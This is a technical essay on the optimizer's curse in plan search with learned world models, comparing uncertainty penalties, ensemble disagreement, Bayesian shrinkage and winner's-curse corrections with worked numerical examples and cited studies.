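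Suppose one project has an estimate of 10 million euros and an error scale of 4 million, and a second has an estimate of 8 million and an error scale of 1 million. If the firm needs at least 6 million, the first project has a robustness of 1 and the second a robustness of 2, so the second is safer. If it needs 7.5 million, the figures are 0.63 and 0.50, so the first is the better choice. How much to deduct for uncertainty therefore depends partly on what the decision has to achieve, which a planner with one fixed penalty does not take into account.

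### A guarantee for any number of plans

The penalty in the example had to grow with the length of the list because no multiple of the standard deviation covers every normally distributed error. In the laboratory auctions, no signal was off by more than $e$, so deducting $e$ was safe against any number of rivals. A planner can have the same protection if it knows a limit on the error in its estimate of each plan.

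Write $V(a)$ for the estimated value of plan $a$ and $\mu(a)$ for its true value, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $u(a)$. The planner chooses the plan $\hat a$ with the highest value of $V(a) - u(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the truly best of the plans it has scored. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu(\hat a) &\ge V(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \\
&\ge V(a^*) - u(a^*) \\
&\ge \mu(a^*) - 2u(a^*) .
\end{aligned}
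$$

The first line holds because the model's estimate for the chosen plan is too high by at most $u(\hat a)$. The second holds because the chosen plan has the highest penalized estimate, and the third because the model's estimate for the best plan is too low by at most $u(a^*)$. The chosen plan is therefore worse than the best plan by at most $2u(a^*)$.

The proof doesn't use the number of plans, and the errors can follow any distribution and be correlated in any way. Unlike Ben-Haim's proof of the optimizer's curse, it doesn't require the plans to be listed before the search begins. The limit covers every possible plan, including those that CEM adds because of earlier errors.

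The first line of the proof alone shows that the chosen plan is worth at least its penalized estimate. A planner can therefore safely prefer the plan to stopping whenever that estimate is higher than the value of stopping.

With the penalty, the most a planner can lose depends on the uncertainty about the best plan, not the chosen one. Without it, a planner that picks the highest $V(a)$ can lose as much as $u(a^*) + u(\hat a)$. Suppose the model is accurate to within 0.1 for the best plan and to within 5 for some far-fetched plan. A planner choosing by the estimate alone could lose as much as 5.1, but with the penalty it would lose at most 0.2.

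The same argument works for any plan the planner has scored, not only the best one. If the planner scores a demonstrated plan whose value the model predicts to within 0.1, the plan it chooses can't be more than 0.2 worse than the demonstration. The guarantee only compares scored plans, so it doesn't help a planner whose search never finds a good one.

If $u$ is the same for all plans, subtracting the penalty doesn't change which plan ranks highest, so the planner can leave it out. When the same error bound holds for every plan, choosing the plan with the highest estimate loses at most twice that bound. Lu and colleagues' result has this form, limiting a planner's loss to twice the largest remaining error.

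### Why a small average error is not enough

Training a world model makes its errors small on average, but its largest error can still be large. Suppose that plans are worth between 0 and 1, and that a model predicts the value of 8,999 of them perfectly but gives the last one, which is worth nothing, an estimate of 1.1. The average error is about 0.0001, yet the planner chooses the worthless plan, even if another plan is worth 1.

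If the average size of the errors over $N$ plans is $\varepsilon$, a single plan can have an error as large as $N\varepsilon$. For 9,000 plans and an average of 0.01, that is 90, which is too large to be a useful limit. Limiting the average squared error gives a somewhat tighter bound. If the squared errors average $s^2$, no error can exceed $s\sqrt{N}$, or $95s$ for 9,000 plans. If the errors were independent and normal, the largest would be only $3.8s$ on average, but using that figure requires knowing the distribution of the errors, which can't be determined from an average.

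Both limits also assume that the average is over the same plans the planner compares. A model's training error is an average over recorded behaviour, so it would barely change even if the model made a huge error on a type of plan that is rare in the recordings.

Testing the model on additional plans is only a weak substitute for a uniform bound. If a researcher tries 1,000 random plans and finds no error above some limit, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such plans exceed it. That allows 27 exceptions among 9,000 candidates. To reduce that to one, the researcher would have to try about 27,000 plans. The result would still apply only to plans drawn in the same way as the test plans, and a planner that follows its own estimates doesn't draw plans at random.

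In the auctions, the experimenter chose $e$ and told the bidders its value. A planner also has to estimate how far its learned model may be wrong about each plan, because nobody can supply that figure.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If their predictions for a plan differ, at least some of them must be wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, use this disagreement as a penalty in a system that learns partly from real experience and partly from experience simulated by its own world model. Each time the system has to choose an action in the simulation, it proceeds as follows:

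1. The policy, a network that proposes actions, suggests several candidates.
2. The world model predicts what would follow from each candidate over a number of steps, with the policy choosing the later actions.
3. The system adds up the predicted rewards along the way.
4. It subtracts the ensemble's disagreement at each step, multiplied by a fixed weight.
5. It takes the candidate with the highest result.

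The disagreement at one step is the variance of the networks' predicted next states. When the system acts in the real environment, it adds the disagreement instead of subtracting it. This leads it to promising situations that the model hasn't learned well, and the new data improve the model there.

Earlier methods also penalized uncertain predictions, including two from 2020 that Wang and colleagues cite, MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues) and MOPO (Yu and colleagues). Wang and colleagues argue that earlier methods evaluate only the current step, after the model has simulated it. An action can have a predictable immediate result and still lead to unfamiliar states three steps later, and adding up the disagreement over several steps can reveal this in advance.

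Wang and colleagues report that the methods they combined with their system needed about half as much real experience as before. Performance improved by 16.9% on one set of simulated control tasks, 32.8% on a second and 9.6% on tasks with camera images. These figures reflect both the penalty and the search for new experience, so they don't show how much the penalty achieves alone. A planner that works from fixed recordings has only the penalty, because it can't collect new data where its model is uncertain.

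The penalty also differs from the $u(a)$ in the proof. Disagreement measures how much the predicted states vary, while the guarantee requires a bound on the error in a plan's value. The penalty's weight has to convert one into the other, and a weight that works for one kind of plan may be far too small for another.

For planners that use CEM, the evidence from 2026 modestly favours penalizing disagreement. The penalty improved Tian and colleagues' results on Wall, though less than their round-trip check did, and it contributed to the small gain that Lu and colleagues got from combining three checkpoints.

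### Models that agree and are wrong

Ensembles miss some errors. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources of wrong predictions: chance in the environment, too little training, and model inadequacy, which means the model is too simple to represent the environment however much it trains. An ensemble mainly detects too little training, because networks with scarce data fill in the gaps differently. With enough data, networks that are each too simple can settle on the same best approximation, so they no longer disagree even though they are still wrong.

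Talvitie and colleagues study learners that rely on a model only where it seems reliable. Such a learner estimates the value of an action at several horizons. The shortest estimate uses only what really happened, and the longer ones add predicted steps. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty of the estimate at horizon $i$, the learner gives it the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j/\tau}} ,$$

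where the constant $\tau$ determines how sharply the weight falls as the uncertainty rises. Where the model is very uncertain, the learner falls back on ordinary Q-learning from real experience. A penalty makes an uncertain plan less attractive, whereas this method gives the prediction itself less influence.

The researchers tested several measures of uncertainty in a small simulated hallway. The agent loses 1 point for every step to the right and needs ten steps to reach a prize at the far end. It wins the prize only if it arrives while a status light is at full intensity. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires the last two readings, and the model uses only the latest. Two other lights both come on when the agent has won. The model assigns each a one-in-three chance of coming on and treats them as independent, so its estimated chance of winning is one in nine, an error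 that no amount of training would correct.

Ordinary Q-learning found its way to the prize without a model. Learners that trusted the model at every horizon failed to learn a good strategy, even when they used only a single predicted step. The results with selective use depended on how the learner measured uncertainty:

- The first measure added up the variance of everything the model predicted. It was too cautious, because the status light is always hard to predict, although it seldom matters. The learner hardly used the model and did about as well as Q-learning.
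- The second measure simulated 10 or 40 possible futures and took the variance of their estimated values. This ignores uncertainty that has no effect on the value, and the learner could then make good use of the model.

The second measure failed when the researchers replaced the two prize lights with ten and kept the rest of the task the same. The model's predicted chance of winning, $p$, fell from one in nine to one in 59,049. If winning adds a fixed amount to the value, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it became about 5,800 times smaller. This made the model's predictions look far more certain, though they were at least as wrong as before, and the learner did worse than Q-learning.

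Talvitie and colleagues therefore recommend using the range between the lowest and highest values possible under the model, which doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to each outcome. Taking the range from 40 simulated futures worked better than taking their variance, but with ten lights it still did worse than Q-learning, because the simulations sometimes missed the extreme outcomes. Their method, bounding-box inference, calculates the range directly. It keeps a lowest and a highest value for each variable, and at each step the model predicts the lowest and highest values that could follow. They found that this reliably supports selective use of a model.

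This kind of range is closer to the proof's $u(a)$ than a variance is, but it also comes from the model. If the model rules out something that can happen, the range omits it too. The range can also be too wide, because a box around all the variables includes combinations of values that never occur.

### Plans whose uncertainty is underestimated

A planner with a penalty still picks the plan with the highest of many imperfect estimates. It now favours plans whose value the model overrates by more than the penalty subtracts, and so also favours plans whose uncertainty is underestimated. The guarantee fails if the planner chooses a plan that the model overrates by more than $u(a)$.

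Very few such plans are needed. In an earlier example, one in a hundred of 9,000 equally valuable plans had an error typically ten times as large as an ordinary plan's, which had standard deviation $s$. Suppose the planner now subtracts from each plan's estimated value four times the assumed standard deviation of its error, but treats some of the extreme plans as ordinary.

| Penalty | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
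|---|---|
| None | $25s$ |
| Misses one extreme plan in ten | $15s$ |
| Misses one extreme plan in a hundred | $6s$ |
| Misses none | $3.8s$ |

A method that recognizes 90% of the extreme plans still gives too small a penalty to about nine of them among the 9,000. One of these nearly always has the highest penalized estimate. Even so, the penalty reduces the overestimate by 40%, and a better method reduces it much further.

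The table assumes a fixed list of plans in which the missed ones occur at random. The problem is worse with CEM, because it samples more plans like a missed one, and the penalty is likely to miss these for the same reason. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check also lost some of its benefit on Wall when the search ran longer.

The guarantee did not depend on the number of plans, but that number therefore matters again when the estimated uncertainty is sometimes too low. If one plan in a thousand is extreme but looks ordinary, a list of 100 plans has about a 10% chance of containing one. A list of 9,000 almost always contains several, and the penalty does nothing to stop the planner from choosing one.

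## Does a Bayesian correction hold however large the search?

An uncertainty penalty may have to grow with the number of plans, but the remedy Smith and Winkler propose for the optimizer's curse is the same for three options as for thousands. The analyst describes how the true values of such options usually vary, which is the prior, and how large the errors in the estimates tend to be. Bayes' rule combines both with the estimates to produce a posterior, which describes the likely true values given everything the analyst knows. The analyst then ranks the options by posterior mean, which is each option's average true value under the posterior, instead of by estimated value.

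### Shrinking the estimates

Suppose that true values vary normally around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that an estimate $V$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat v = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(V-m) .$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves the estimate towards the average $m$. It moves a noisy estimate further than an accurate one. In the earlier example of projects worth 10 million euros on average, true values and errors varied equally, so the formula halves each estimate's distance from 10 million. The average estimate of the best-looking project shrinks from 12.4 to 11.2 million on a list of three, and from 20.8 to 15.4 million on a list of 9,000. Both results match the average true value of the best-looking project, although the formula doesn't include the number of projects.

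If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the client's expectations but does not change the ranking. Unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose a rough study puts one project at 14 million, with a typical error of 4 million, and a careful study puts another at 13 million, with a typical error of 1 million. The first estimate shrinks to 10.8 million and the second to 12.4 million, so the client should choose the second project.

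The original estimates need correcting even though they are unbiased, meaning that projects truly worth 11 million get estimates of 11 million on average. But projects estimated at 12.4 million are worth only 11.2 million on average. A client knows the estimate but not the true value, so the second average is the relevant one. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage in which Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning".

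### Why the number of plans drops out

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that choosing by posterior mean removes the disappointment. Write $D$ for everything the planner knows when it chooses, $\mu_i$ for the true value of plan $i$, and $\hat v_i$ for its posterior mean, the average of $\mu_i$ given $D$. If the planner chooses plan $c$, then

$$E[\hat v_c - \mu_c \mid D] = \hat v_c - E[\mu_c \mid D] = 0 .$$

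Given $D$, $c$ is fixed and $\hat v_c$ is by definition the average of $\mu_c$. The average difference between them is therefore zero for every $D$, and so is zero overall. The proof still works if the search uses random numbers, because they carry no information about the true values.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans or require a fixed list. CEM's later candidates depend on the scores of earlier ones, but the planner calculates those scores from its model, which comes from the recordings. Searching works out what the model implies about more plans but adds no data about the world. So if the posterior was correct before the search, it is still correct afterwards, and a further deduction for the 9,000 candidates would make the estimate too low.

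The same source shows that the correction also improves the choice itself. If $j$ is the plan with the highest original estimate, the chosen plan is better than $j$ by $\hat v_c - \hat v_j$ on average, which can't be negative. The same reasoning extends to longer searches, because additional candidates can't lower the highest posterior mean, and the chosen plan's true value equals that mean on average. With correct posterior means, a planner that kept the best plan it had scored would therefore never do worse on average by searching longer, whereas DINO-WM's planner did worse on Wall when it searched longer.

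But "on average" here means across all the worlds that are possible under the prior, and a robot acts in only one of them. If friction in that world is unusually high, the robot's plans may do worse than predicted every time. The theorem guarantees only that plans in low-friction worlds will do better than predicted to the same extent.

### Must a Bayesian adjust for selection?

Statisticians have disputed whether this result is as general as it looks. In 1994 A. P. Dawid argued that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, 2020, *Bayesian Selective Inference*). Other statistical methods do require an adjustment, and Dawid found the contrast paradoxical.

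Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrates Dawid's claim with drug tests. The true effects have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 4, so the formula shrinks each measured effect to a fifth. Senn simulated tests of ten drugs, picking a drug at random in half of them and the drug with the highest measured effect in the other half. For each additional unit of measured effect, the true effect rose by 0.19 in the first group and 0.20 in the second. A drug with a measured effect of 4 has an expected true effect of about 0.8, whether the researcher picked it at random or because it came first. Senn explains that someone who can state the prior exactly already knows the whole population of drugs, so the other nine results, which are a sample from that population, add no information.

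Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives a case where an adjustment is necessary. Students' abilities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their grades measure ability with an error of the same size, and a college admits everyone with a positive grade. A professor who meets a student with a grade of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, the ordinary posterior mean. In a second version, each student's ability stays fixed while their grade is redrawn until it is positive. Even the weakest students then end up with a positive grade, so a grade of 1 is weaker evidence of ability and the professor should predict only 0.10.

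In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to product tests at Meta. The ordinary posterior is enough if the company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, but the company has to adjust that posterior if it tests a single change several times and counts only the successful tests.

In these cases, selection calls for an adjustment only if it hides data. Someone who also saw the failed tests could include them in $D$ and would need no adjustment. A planner is normally in this position, because all its candidates' scores come from recordings that it has used in full. This would change if its developers trained ten world models, each on a different set of recordings, and kept only the most optimistic one.

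Rasines and Young recommend adjusting anyway, because it isn't always clear which case applies. They also want a method to work for each possible true value, not only on average over the prior. In one of their examples, an analyst reports only positive measurements, and the unadjusted 90% intervals are right on average but badly wrong when the true value is low. This can happen even when average disappointment is zero, just as the robot can still do badly in a world with high friction.

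Both sides agree that the prior matters more after selection. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most extreme estimates. The 95% intervals contained 888 of those 932 true values under the correct prior, but only 610 under a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally likely and so leaves the estimates unshrunk. Yet the flat prior's intervals contained 95% of all 100,000 true values, so a check without selection would not have revealed the problem.

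### One posterior for all the plans

The planner has to condition on all its information, so it can't correct each plan separately when the plans' values or errors are related. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the errors are independent, and the true values have a correlation of 0.8, as they might for similar plans. Correcting each plan separately halves every estimate. The next table compares the result with the real advantage of the best-looking plan over an average one.

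| Plans | Estimated advantage | After plan-by-plan correction | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 9,000 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Because the differences between similar plans' estimates are mostly error, the planner should shrink them to a sixth of their size. If instead the errors had the 0.8 correlation and the true values were independent, halving the differences would shrink them too much. The best-looking of three plans would have a real advantage of 0.8, but halving would give an estimate of 0.5.

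A planner can't specify a separate correlation for every pair of plans, but it can get all of them from a posterior over world models. If it is unsure about the friction, for instance, it can consider several models with different frictions, each weighted by its probability given the recordings. The posterior mean of plan $a$ is then

$$\hat v(a) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, v_M(a) ,$$

where $v_M(a)$ is the plan's value if model $M$ is right. Because every plan is evaluated in the same set of worlds, the calculation includes the errors that plans share. Suppose that low, medium and high friction are equally likely. One hard push is worth 1 with low friction and nothing otherwise, and a series of gentle pushes is worth 0.6 in all three cases. The averages are 0.33 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the gentle pushes. A planner with only the low-friction model would choose the hard one.

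The planner has to average the values and not the predicted states. If half the models place the block one unit to the left of the goal and half place it one unit to the right, the average prediction is exactly on the goal, but the squared distance is 1 in either case. If all the models use the same encoder, so that their latent states are comparable, the average cost is

$$E\lVert z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2 = \lVert E z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2 + E\lVert z_H - E z_H\rVert^2 .$$

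The last term measures how much the models disagree. For a squared distance, the Bayesian correction is therefore an uncertainty penalty on the average prediction. In the theory, the weight of this penalty is fixed at one, however many plans there are.

In practice a planner can average over only a limited number of models, which brings back some of the curse. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a plan's value across the posterior. With five models drawn at random, the average typically differs from the exact posterior mean by $\sigma/\sqrt5$, and the search favours plans for which it is too high. For 9,000 equally good plans with independent errors, the disappointment is $1.7\sigma$. Reducing it to $0.1\sigma$ would take about 1,500 models. These errors come from the calculation, not from missing data, so more computing power can remove them.

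### An error scale that is half the real one

A planner's prior and its assumptions about errors will never be exactly right. Suppose its posterior mean for plan $a$ exceeds the correct one by $g(a)$. By the same proof as before, the average disappointment is then the average of $g(c)$, the excess for the chosen plan. With three options, $g(c)$ is usually an ordinary value of $g$. A long search for high posterior means tends to find plans with large $g$, so the optimizer's curse returns, with $g$ in place of the original error.

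Suppose a familiar plan is known to be worth exactly 1. The true values of unfamiliar plans vary normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The planner has the right prior but assumes these errors have a standard deviation of only 1. It therefore shrinks the estimates to a fifth of their size, when it should shrink them to about a seventeenth.

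| Unfamiliar plans | Chance of choosing one | Predicted value of the choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| 9,000 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.46 |

With three unfamiliar plans, the planner loses almost no value from the mistake. With thousands, it always finds an estimate above 5, enough to make it abandon the familiar plan, and it loses more than half the value it could have had. The slight rise in the last row occurs because a longer list contains some better unfamiliar plans. With the correct error scale, an unfamiliar plan would need an estimate above 17 to be chosen, more than eight standard deviations from the average, so the planner would choose the familiar plan in every row.

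A planner could realistically make a mistake of this size if it estimates its errors from the disagreement between several versions of its model. Lu and colleagues estimated that only a fifth of the candidate-specific error variance was independent between versions of LeWM on PushT. The spread between such versions would give an error scale of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the real one.

If the planner underestimated the errors of all plans equally, and the plans' true values varied equally, it would still rank the plans in the same order. Only the predicted value of the chosen plan would be too high.

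### When a very high estimate should count for less

In the normal formula, a higher estimate always means a higher posterior mean, but it may not if the errors are heavy-tailed. The next table shows the posterior mean for several estimates under three sets of assumptions. In the first two, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed errors follow the same t-distribution as in the earlier comparison of long lists. The last column uses the formula of Mudd and colleagues, who assume normal errors and allow for a few very large true effects. Both variance settings in that formula are 1.

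| Estimate | Both normal | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the posterior mean is highest for an estimate of about 3 and falls for larger estimates. An estimate of 10 gives a lower posterior mean than an estimate of 1, because it almost certainly comes from a huge error.

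On a list of 9,000 plans with such errors, the plan with the highest estimate had an average true value of only 0.3. A planner that chose by posterior mean would pick a plan with an estimate near 3 and get about 1.5, but only if it modeled the errors as heavy-tailed. If it modeled them as normal, it would halve all the estimates, still choose the plan with the highest one, and predict a value of more than 8.

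Mudd and colleagues want their correction to get weaker for extreme results, so that it changes the strongest findings little. That is reasonable for product tests, where averaging over many users makes the errors nearly normal and a few changes may have very large effects. A robot's planner is more likely to face the opposite, with limited true values and a few huge errors.

### Planning with several possible worlds

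Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to act from fixed recordings, already uses posteriors over worlds. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a prior over the rules by which the environment changes, updates it with the recordings, and looks for the policy (way of acting) that performs best on average under the posterior. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), researchers used to represent this uncertainty as a distribution over a network's weights, while methods that scale to large networks approximate the posterior over the environment's behaviour directly. These methods often use a small ensemble of networks, which can make the same mistakes.

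*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) distinguishes planning with a fixed belief from planning that expects the belief to change. With a fixed belief $P$, the planner predicts each step with a weighted mixture of all the models:

$$\bar T_P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_T P(T)\,T(s' \mid s,a) ,$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability, according to model $T$, that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. For a long plan, this mixture can hide a shared error, because simulating with it amounts to drawing a new model at every step. Suppose that half the models move a block 1 millimetre too far with each push, and half move it 1 millimetre too little. If one of them is right throughout, the block ends up 25 millimetres from the average prediction after 25 pushes, a squared distance of 625. In the mixture, the deviations partly cancel and the average squared distance is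 only 25. To avoid this, the planner can draw a model once and use it for the whole plan.

Bayes-adaptive planning takes into account that the robot will learn from what happens. After each action, the planner multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model gave to the observed result, then rescales the products to add up to one. A plan can then include an action whose main benefit is information.

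Suppose two models are equally likely. A risky plan is worth 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and a safe plan is worth 0.6 under both. A planner that keeps its belief fixed values the risky plan at 0.5, so it chooses the safe one. Now suppose the planner can first try a test push, which reduces the final value by 0.05 and moves the block with 80% probability under the first model and 20% under the second. If the block moves, the first model's probability rises to 80% and the risky plan is worth 0.8. If it doesn't, the planner chooses the safe plan. The two results are equally likely, so testing first is worth 0.7 minus 0.05, or 0.65, which is more than the safe plan alone.

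*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same principle, in which the software explores when the expected benefit of reducing its uncertainty exceeds what it loses by exploring. It cites a proof that such adaptive policies do strictly better than fixed ones in simple problems resembling a repeated choice between slot machines. Those problems differ considerably from a search over 9,000 plans with a large network. A planner that executes a whole plan without observing anything along the way can't benefit from adapting, though it can still average over models.

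These methods are also limited by the set of worlds they consider. If the planner treated the flawed Wall recordings as accurate, its posterior would concentrate further on the wrong step size with each additional recording. The planner could avoid this only if its prior included the possibility of faulty recordings.

### Where the prior comes from

One objection to the Bayesian remedy is that the prior is itself an estimate. Ben-Haim describes the remedy and then asks where the probability distributions would come from, which is partly why he prefers a method without probabilities.

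A vague prior does not protect against the optimizer's curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that a flat enough prior leaves the estimates practically unchanged, yet the proof still implies zero disappointment. That result holds only if true values really are spread as widely as the prior assumes, and then the options would usually be so far apart that errors hardly affected the choice. If the true values lie close together, the planner's disappointment is practically as large as it would be without the correction.

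Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, adds that a prior that is vague about one drug is extremely precise about the population of drugs. The prior specifies the exact shape of the distribution of true effects across drugs, which a researcher could establish only by knowing dozens, hundreds or even thousands of those effects.

The usual reply is a hierarchical model, which treats the prior's mean and spread as unknown too and learns them from data. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler and his own team arrived at it independently. A puzzle by a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how it can work. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each is labelled with an estimate of how many. The first label, 50, is exact. The other nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each includes an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die.

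The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. Each label should therefore keep only 7% of its distance from the average of 48.6, which turns the 60 into 49.4. The box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice, and in fact the other nine all contain 45. Nine labels give only a rough estimate of the spread, but here that is enough to make the right decision.

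Mudd and colleagues learn their prior from past experiments. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) checked the results on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated. Shrinkage with one spread for all experiments reduced the average error of the original estimates by 12%, and their method, which adjusts the spread for each experiment, reduced it by 21%. The prior doesn't have to be perfect for shrinkage to help, at least when the errors are well understood.

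Senn (2013) says in a blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, that a hierarchical model partly restores the intuition that selection should matter. In his 2008 paper's model, the estimated effect of one drug depends on how many related drugs the researcher tested and how well they did, though still not on whether the drug ranked first. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed structure. Suppose a drug has a measured effect of 3, and 99 related drugs average 1. Using Senn's settings, the drug's expected effect is 1.0 if all drugs in the class are equally effective, and 2.2 if three quarters of the variation in true effects lies within the class.

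To learn its prior from the candidates, a planner also needs to know how large the errors in their scores are. The dice in the puzzle had a known size, and the number of users in a product test shows how accurate the result is, but a world model's scores come with no such figure. Their variance combines the variance of the true values with that of the errors. If 9,000 independent scores have a variance of 2, the true values might account for 1 or for only 0.2, so the right shrinkage factor could be a half or a tenth. Scoring more plans gives a more precise estimate of the total variance but doesn't show how much of it is error. For that, the planner needs results from plans that a robot has actually carried out.

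## Do statistical corrections for selection hold for plans from a learned model?

A planner without a trustworthy prior can use corrections that don't need one. Statisticians can work out how far a winning estimate tends to be too high, estimate the winner again from separate data, or calculate the bias from the data already used. These methods remove the bias that comes from choosing among chance errors, but not the errors a model would make whichever sample of data it learned from. A search also favors plans that those remaining errors make look better than they are.

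### Correcting for a narrow win

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the distribution of an estimate given that it was the highest. Suppose that two estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner has an estimate of $x$ and a true value of $\mu$, and the runner-up has an estimate of $r$. Before the comparison, the winner's estimate could have fallen anywhere around $\mu$. Given that it won, it must lie above $r$, so the chance that it is at least $x$ is

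$$P(X \ge x \mid X \ge r) = \frac{\bar\Phi(x-\mu)}{\bar\Phi(r-\mu)} ,$$

where $\bar\Phi(y)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw exceeds $y$. The corrected estimate is the $\mu$ for which this chance is one half, which makes it equally likely to be too high or too low. The $\mu$ for which the chance is 5% is a lower bound that holds 95% of the time. As Sood (2024) shows in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, the distance from the winner's estimate to this bound depends only on its lead over the runner-up, however many other options there are.

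| Lead over the runner-up | Deduction for the corrected estimate | Deduction for the 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 30 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, and its lower bound is close to 1.64 standard errors below its estimate, as it would be without selection. The correction is very large when the winner leads only narrowly. Suppose two projects have estimates of 12.0 and 11.8 million euros, each with a standard error of 2 million, so the winner leads by 0.1 standard errors. If its true value were near 11.8 million, it would usually have won by more than that, so the small lead points to a much lower true value. The corrected estimate for the winner is minus 1.7 million euros.

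Andrews and colleagues apply the method to a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, but when the government copied its programme at 12 other sites, earnings there fell by $1,135 relative to the control group. In simulations based on the trial, the ordinary estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time. Yet the correction hardly changed the actual San Jose estimate, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that selection alone can't explain the disappointing replication.

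In their second example, where many options had similar estimates, they selected neighbourhoods in 50 American urban regions by how much children from poor families later earned there. The average 95% interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without a correction and 21.5 points with the conditional one. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend, in most cases, a hybrid method, which gave intervals of 3.6 points. It first calculates intervals wide enough to hold for all the options at once, and then, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains, uses them to limit the length of the conditional interval. In exchange, the hybrid guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners, not for each winner separately, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out.

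In planning, the best-looking plan nearly always leads the runner-up by a small margin. If 9,000 plans are equally valuable and their errors are independent, the lead is typically 0.17 standard deviations. The correction then subtracts just under 4 standard deviations from the plan's estimated value, close to the average overestimate of 3.8. But the conditional lower bound is about 18 standard deviations below the original estimate, while a bound that holds for all 9,000 plans at once is only 4.4 below it.

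The planner would also have to know how strongly the errors are correlated. If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the same derivation applies with the lead $x-r$ replaced by $(x-r)/(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 1, and the corrected estimate in the project example rises from minus 1.7 million to 11.4 million. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, note that the hybrid method also relies on normal errors whose covariance is known or can be estimated. The planner cannot directly measure whether the correlation between two similar plans' errors is 0.9 or 0.99.

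Another way to get shorter intervals is to make the choice partly random. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this and selects nearly as well as picking the highest estimates. Randomness shortens the intervals because the winner's estimate no longer has to lie above a sharp threshold.

### Choosing with half of the data

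Sample splitting avoids these calculations. The analyst divides the data into two parts, chooses an option with one and estimates its value with the other. If estimates from the second part are unbiased for every option, the estimate for the chosen option is right on average, as with a new study from an independent consultant. The analyst doesn't have to know how the choice was made.

Less data leads to worse choices. In the earlier example of three projects whose true values and errors varied equally, choosing with all the data gained 1.2 million euros over an average project. Using half the data would make the errors about 1.4 times as large and reduce the gain to 1.0 million. In the simulations of the job-training trial, splitting the data in half lowered the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%.

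A planner's developers could split the recordings in the same way and train one world model on each half. The planner would search with one model and use the other to predict the value of the chosen plan. This works only if the second model is right on average about that plan.

### Calculating the bias from the same data

Sometimes a formula gives the bias. Suppose a baker has recorded the demand for bread on 20 days and wants to fix the daily stock to minimize the squared error, meaning the squared difference between stock and demand. The stock with the lowest average squared error over those days is the average demand. If demand varies from day to day with variance $v$, the expected squared error is $0.95v$ on the recorded days but $1.05v$ on a new day. With $n$ days the gap is $2v/n$, which the baker can estimate from the same records and add to the average squared error on those days.

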